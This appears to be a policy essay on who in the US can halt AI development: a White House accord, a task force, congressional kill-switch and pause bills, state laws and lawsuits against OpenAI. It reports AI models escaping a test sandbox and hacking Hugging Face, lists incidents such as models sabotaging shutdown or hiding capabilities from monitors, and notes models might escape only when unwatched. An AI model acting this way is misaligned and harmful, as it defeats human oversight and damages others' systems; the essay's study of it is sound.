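The administration defends voluntary review partly as a way to avoid slowing AI development. In its order, it promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and Trump said he rejected the May draft because of competition with China. BGR calls the voluntary system "a workable starting point", while noting that some people may object to the 30-day window. The NSA can also raise or lower its threshold as models improve, whereas Congress would have to amend a statute. Voluntary review also gave officials early access to models when no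 law required developers to provide it.

These are decent arguments for leaving technical thresholds out of a statute. They are much weaker arguments for a secret process, because an agency can publish a flexible rule and revise it. The two sides also disagree less than the word "licensing" suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

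### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September the concern had widened from what hackers could do with AI models to what the models did by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems during testing. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a short agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. (Later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.)

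The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
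4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This remit is wider than the June order's because it includes training and more than one kind of danger. But under the June order government experts examine the model themselves, while under the accord each company hires its own examiner. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model breaking out of its test environment. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to get it fixed. If the board decides the fix would delay a launch too much, the accord gives no agency the power to overrule it.

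New evidence of that risk emerged on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The board committee is meant to help when an internal team finds a problem but executives overrule it, and it may, if its members are willing to oppose the executives.

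Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. Amodei was less satisfied and called the accord "a start". According to its text, Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

The government also has political ties to these companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that anyone received a favour, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are lenient because a company is safe or because it is friendly to the administration.

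The accord originally set no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also have until then to announce a plan and timetable for their technical controls. They promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

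The deadlines let people check whether a company has kept at least its simpler promises. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to learn whether the auditor found anything because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could comply with weak standards.

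### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials who set these dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

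Trump did not say what powers the task force would have when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its members have powers in their other jobs. For instance, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceptive business practices, and might argue that a company deceived its customers by advertising an audit that never took place. But the task force has so far worked by meeting the companies and agreeing on dates with them.

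The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so the task force may have to recommend whether self-policing is enough before any auditor has reported.

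### Companies that stop themselves

None of these arrangements stops a training run, but Anthropic chose to delay one itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

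Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The June order has no effect on this internal use, where a powerful model could speed up work on its successor.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that a six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the pause. One would expect a small effect when a single company waits, since its competitors can carry on training and its own researchers are still at work. The estimate covers only the time gained, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks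 to make its weights much harder to steal.

Anthropic's competitors could read the same estimate as a reason not to pause at all, because other companies would catch up. This is the "someone else will" excuse that Thompson rejects. Still, a company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost, while a stop order applying to all of them would spread it more evenly.

Amodei explained the decision publicly, but no institution is required to question Anthropic about how it used the six weeks. If the company resumed training early, or resumed in January without having improved its security, critics could embarrass it, but no public official would have an order to enforce.

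## Bills in Congress that would assign the power to stop AI

Members of Congress have proposed at least five bills that would halt some part of AI development or let an official halt it. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Bill | What it would stop | Who decides | Trigger | Status |
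|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Use of a model after release | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Introduced 23 July 2026; in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, release or use inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced 23 July 2026; in two House committees, with revisions under way |
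| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development for a time | Congress, then a new cabinet-level agency | The law itself for the pause; a system's abilities for the ban | Announced 3 September 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress | The law itself | Announced 25 March 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release without a government test | Department of Energy, which runs the tests | Computing power above a set threshold | Announced September 2025 |

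### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, networks and other essential systems.

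The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could exempt the newest models from an order. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so it would not qualify if the test applies to each model separately. If the test applies to all of a company's large models together, the biggest developers would easily qualify. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

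Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The department would also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" once they knew about it. There are four kinds:

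- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

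The last of these is very broad. The bill lists altering safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control. That would include a coding agent switching off a restriction that slows its work, even if an engineer restores it the same afternoon and nobody is hurt. The Secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over this, because an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Still, such incidents may be common, so an official who wanted to act against a company could have many to choose from.

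In another respect, the power is narrow. The Secretary can issue an order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a danger that has not yet caused an incident is not enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, describes it differently. In a statement that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), he said it would empower the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" in the passage about what companies must be technically able to do, not in the conditions for issuing an order.

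A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection. It must also report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions it ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. The bill gives customers neither option, so a business like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order against Anthropic's models, would need another legal basis for its case. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

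A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered technology, so ignoring an order would make no commercial sense for it. The largest developers earn far more and might be able to afford the fine for a while, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against them.

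Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes the party's fourth-ranking member there.

### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

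On 21 July 2026, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week before OpenAI's disclosure. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model caused the breach together while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

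The models escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the test. They spent four days on the internet and used exposed logins to access at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Lieu's office presents the breach as one of the problems the bill addresses. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during such a test. OpenAI described the test as an "internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". On a plain reading of the bill, OpenAI could argue that no covered incident took place and that the Secretary therefore had no power to issue an order.

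The department could reasonably reply that the test ended when the models left the sandbox, and that everything they did afterwards counts. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could argue that its models were still carrying out the task they were given in the test. A court would have to choose between these readings, perhaps weeks after an emergency order.

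Some exclusion is justified because developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would do less of this if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown. That reason doesn't apply once a model attacks somebody else's computers. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the exclusion to tests that affect only systems whose owners have agreed to take part. The department could not make this change itself, because its power to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

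It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and Lieu's office describes it as a response to "deployed" models that go wrong. But a company covered because of its commercial products must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. An expensive model that OpenAI used only internally might therefore qualify. On either reading, the bill would not cover a company that had built a powerful model but sold nothing.

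The Secretary would find it harder to stop training. The bill lists stopping a model from running, cutting off access and shutting it down, but does not mention halting a training run. The list is not exhaustive, so a Secretary might try to halt one, but the company would have a strong argument that Congress had not authorised it.

Even a valid order might not have achieved much in July. By the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers without necessarily affecting the stronger model. The 15-day reporting rule might not have helped either. If OpenAI learned of the breach when Hugging Face reported it, the deadline would have been about 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed the breach before then.

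The bill fits the June order against Anthropic even less well. Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5's safeguards against human misuse had failed, while the covered incidents mostly concern models that act against their developers' wishes. The department could argue that Fable 5 pursued a goal Anthropic had not intended, but Anthropic could reply that the researchers were testing the model. The Commerce Department could still use export law, since nothing in the Kill Switch Act makes it the only way to shut down a model.

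### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a much wider power. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan lead its six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. Most of its 74 pages concern audits, incident reports and published safety plans, but section 8 would let the Secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. It is the only one of the five bills that would expressly let an official stop work on a particular model before release.

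The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
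3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must send it to four congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with sensitive parts removed. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defy an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by renaming a copy.

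The trigger depends on how "catastrophic risk" and "imminent" are defined. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could apparently be months away.

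*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the emergency power applies only at this high level of harm. The required number of casualties is high, but the loose definition of "imminent" makes the trigger easier to meet than it sounds. After the Hugging Face breach, Commerce could have argued that a model able to escape and hack a real company might do a billion dollars of damage next time, though it would have needed evidence beyond the breach itself to support that figure.

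The FRONTIER Act would also handle the reporting of such a breach better, giving developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, including one during a test. The LessWrong commentary describes a possible side effect. A developer can reduce the number of reported escapes by training a model not to attempt them, but it can also end up with a model that attempts them only when nobody is watching, which would be worse than the original problem.

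Section 8 has its own serious weakness, because no court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A shutdown as short as the one in June could therefore end without the Secretary having to defend it to a judge. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, but 45 days is a long time for a company in the middle of a launch.

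To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would make section 8 the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence instead, and a later Secretary could do the same. The company could sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, but that would be hard to prove without the government's internal records.

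The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they want to protect the public without slowing innovation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill "not perfect" but says it could pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the energy and science committees. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would treat state laws differently, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month.

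### Bills that would halt AI by law

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two bills in which Congress itself would order a stop. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

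*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would define superintelligence broadly. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence, and use "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already qualify as general intelligence. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a court might have to decide whether that requirement covered products already on sale.

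This uncertainty matters more because of the penalties. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, which it compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law can refer to particular materials and devices, but an AI developer may not know until after training whether a model matches human performance. The pause would avoid some of this difficulty by stopping new work before anyone had to measure the result, if the final text clearly defined which work counted as advanced.

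Casar argues that AI too powerful to control should not exist at all, and that "cutting-edge AI technology is less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders also points out that the large developers have promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. A ban would make stopping a duty for every American company at once, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival by doing so. The ban would not bind foreign developers. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but American companies would have to stop before anyone knew whether other countries would agree.

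Sanders's earlier proposal, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction of data centres. It would also stop upgrades, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental harm. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

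Inspectors could enforce a moratorium on new data centres more easily than a limit on a model's abilities, because they can see a building site. But the moratorium would affect dangerous models only slowly and indirectly, because developers could keep training models in existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips. Lifting the moratorium would also require agreement on subjects as different as catastrophic risk and electricity prices, so a dispute about one could keep it in place long after Congress had settled the other.

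The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is less drastic. Developers above a certain computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. This would replace the voluntary tests in President Trump's June order with compulsory ones. The bill would not affect training or internal use before release. The department would have a veto only if developers had to pass the tests as well as take them.

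### Whether a kill switch would create a security weakness

Critics argue that compulsory shutdown mechanisms would make AI more dangerous. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, warns that they would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, encrypted telephone calls. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could listen to suspects, and security experts objected that anyone who stole the keys could listen too. By the same logic, a hostile state that gained control of an AI kill switch could turn off systems that hospitals and banks rely on.

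The comparison is weaker than it looks because Lieu's bill would not give the government a key. The company's own staff would carry out the Secretary's order. Companies that run models on their own servers can already do this, as Anthropic did in June. An attacker who could take over those controls is a danger to the company whether or not the bill passes.

The objection would be stronger if the department's rules required a remote shutdown mechanism in every copy that runs on a customer's own machines. That would create many new targets, some possibly inside power stations. The bill neither requires nor rules out such a design, so the critics could turn out to be right if the department wrote careless rules. But the bill does tell the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup.

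The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown order would be useless by then. But the scenario is also a reason to require companies to build and test shutdown methods that a model cannot reach, such as physical control of the power supply. The bill may be too weak on this point, since its detailed standards for shutting down a model would be voluntary.

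Supporters answer the economic objection more directly than the security one. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argued in the statement from Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know its maker can stop it. Moran said that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Neither addressed sudden loss of service, which was the main harm of the June order to Anthropic's customers. The bill's graduated measures are a better answer to that problem, because suspending a few dangerous accounts would leave everyone else connected.

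### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would order an AI shutdown, what the order would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bills name a cabinet secretary to make that decision, but whether a secretary is the right official depends largely on how long the order would last.

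A secretary can act within hours, which matters if a model is attacking other computers. A judge can also issue an emergency order quickly, but someone has to prepare a case first. An independent commission would usually need a quorum and a vote, although a law could let its chair issue a short order alone. Congress is far too slow to deal with individual models. A law that singled one out might also violate the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or companies without a trial.

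The decision-maker's expertise depends less on the kind of institution than on which part of the government holds the power. CISA knows how to defend networks, but the officials who test frontier models work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce but could ignore its advice. Kristoffersen (2026) cautions in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for thinking through hard policy choices. A cybersecurity agency is a natural choice to respond to the Hugging Face breach, but it has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

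The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to provide this expertise. Licensed outside auditors would also have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers. This improves on the White House accord, under which auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The Secretary could still overrule the experts.

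The risk of abuse is greatest when a secretary holds the power, because the President can dismiss a secretary at any time. An administration could use a stop order to punish a company that had annoyed it. Court review gives some protection against this, but much less against an official who protects a friendly company by doing nothing. Both House bills say the Secretary "may" issue an order, and neither gives anyone a way to force one. Congress could at least require the Secretary to explain in writing any refusal to act on an auditor's warning.

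Voters can hold a secretary to account more easily than a commission or a court, because they know which President appointed the secretary. Responsibility is harder to assign when five commissioners with overlapping terms vote on a decision. Federal judges serve for life, which suits them to checking whether an official followed the law, but not to deciding how much risk the country should accept in return for better AI. That choice belongs with Congress, whose members can write the conditions for stopping AI development into law and then defend their votes at an election.

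A cabinet secretary is probably the best of these options for the first few weeks of an emergency. The case for relying on the secretary weakens as an order continues, because judges have had time to read the evidence and legislators have had time to vote. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by making orders expire, but the Secretary could renew a final order indefinitely. A better rule might end any suspension after six months unless Congress approves it. Congress would then not need to cancel the suspension itself, which under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it can do only by passing a law that the President can veto.

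### Independent commissions and Trump v. Slaughter

None of the five bills gives the power to stop AI to an independent commission, the traditional American way to limit the President's control over a regulator. A commission's members usually come from both parties and serve fixed terms, and the President can remove them only for a serious reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

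*Trump v. Slaughter* challenges that precedent. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect that September while it considered the case, and in December it heard arguments on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

A ruling for the President on that question would remove the main reason to prefer a commission. If the President can fire commissioners who refuse to stop a model, or who insist on stopping one, they are hardly more independent than a cabinet secretary, and they are slower. A ruling for Slaughter would be of limited help to a future AI commission, because *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) had already read the 1935 decision as protecting only expert commissions that do not wield substantial executive power. Ordering a company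 to shut down its main product, and fining it millions of dollars a day for refusing, looks very much like executive power.

Congress could still give a commission the job for other reasons. Several members would have to agree and record their votes, and a President who wanted a different result would have to fire people publicly. These features make political interference more visible and harder, but they do not prevent it. A law that relied on them would also need rules that bind whoever holds the office, such as a narrow trigger, written evidence, an expiry date and early review by a judge.

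## States, local governments and courts as separate checks

Like the President and Congress, American state and local governments can restrict AI. A state can pass its own safety law or sue a developer, and a town can refuse permission for a data centre. Judges mostly check officials, by deciding whether those who try to stop a model have the legal power to do so.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

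SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. The law's main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the use of models inside the company. Developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. This gives California some information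 about internal use, which President Trump's June order does not cover.

The public sees much less of what companies report than the state does. The AI bill exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. From 2027 the emergency office must report on incidents every year, but ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the information will be anonymous and combined. A voter may learn that several serious incidents happened without learning which company was responsible. Employees are a partial safeguard against companies that leave information out of their reports, because the AI law protects staff who report dangers and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

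New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The act differs from California's law more in its enforcement than in its frameworks and model reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds are identical.

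| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |
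| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office |
| Express power to halt a model | None | None |

New York's office can also write rules, which California's cannot do in the same way. But those rules have to implement duties that the legislature created, and a developer would sue if the office gave itself the power to suspend a model.

The California and New York legislatures had both passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and let the Attorney General ask a court to block dangerous conduct, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

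The fines are too small to force a company to stop, since any company subject to them earns more than $1 million a day. SB 53 could do more through its provision that a large developer can be liable for failing to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promises to pause training when a model passes some danger threshold, the Attorney General could fine it for carrying on. The promise would then carry a legal penalty, unlike the voluntary one Anthropic made in November. However, the company writes the framework, and a careful lawyer would advise it not to promise too much. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

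### The attorneys general who sued OpenAI

State officials can also sue AI companies under ordinary consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

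The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe, while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent. They cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that its talk of safety was insincere.

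The complaints also cover AI agents that act against their users' intentions, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July breach, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). All the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

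Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models. The fines could easily exceed those under SB 53, since twenty violations at the top rate would come to $1 million and a judge might count each misled customer as a separate violation.

The request about testing is more unusual because it could give a state court some control over a model before its release. It also faces the biggest obstacles. Consumer law mainly covers how a company treats its customers, but OpenAI tests its models internally and largely outside the states that sued, so Iowa would have to connect those tests to harm in Iowa. Restrictions on testing, like the threat of a shutdown, could also discourage safety tests, though an order to run them only in a secure environment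 would avoid that problem.

A settlement is more likely than a dramatic court order. In August, Meta ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A similar deal with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treats teenagers across the country, although no legislature would have voted on the terms. Voters could still hold the attorneys general responsible, because all eight states elect theirs.

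### Whether federal law should displace state AI laws

The Trump administration wants federal law to displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. On 11 December 2025 the President signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

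The order could not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the Constitution, a state law gives way to a valid federal statute or an agency rule made under one, but not to the President's policy preferences. The order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

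Without a federal AI statute, the task force has to find other grounds for its lawsuits. It could argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but that argument is hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs, even though farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not help the department against a law about catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

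Only Congress can settle the matter, and it has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their control over zoning. Such a law might override much of SB 53 but let the October lawsuits continue, at least where they rely on ordinary consumer law. Iowa's claim about testing would be more vulnerable.

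The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer generally releases the same model everywhere. If California demands a change, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they cannot vote in California. Complying with fifty sets of rules would also cost a small company proportionately more than it would cost Google. And states have no intelligence agencies, so they are poorly equipped to judge whether a foreign government might misuse a model.

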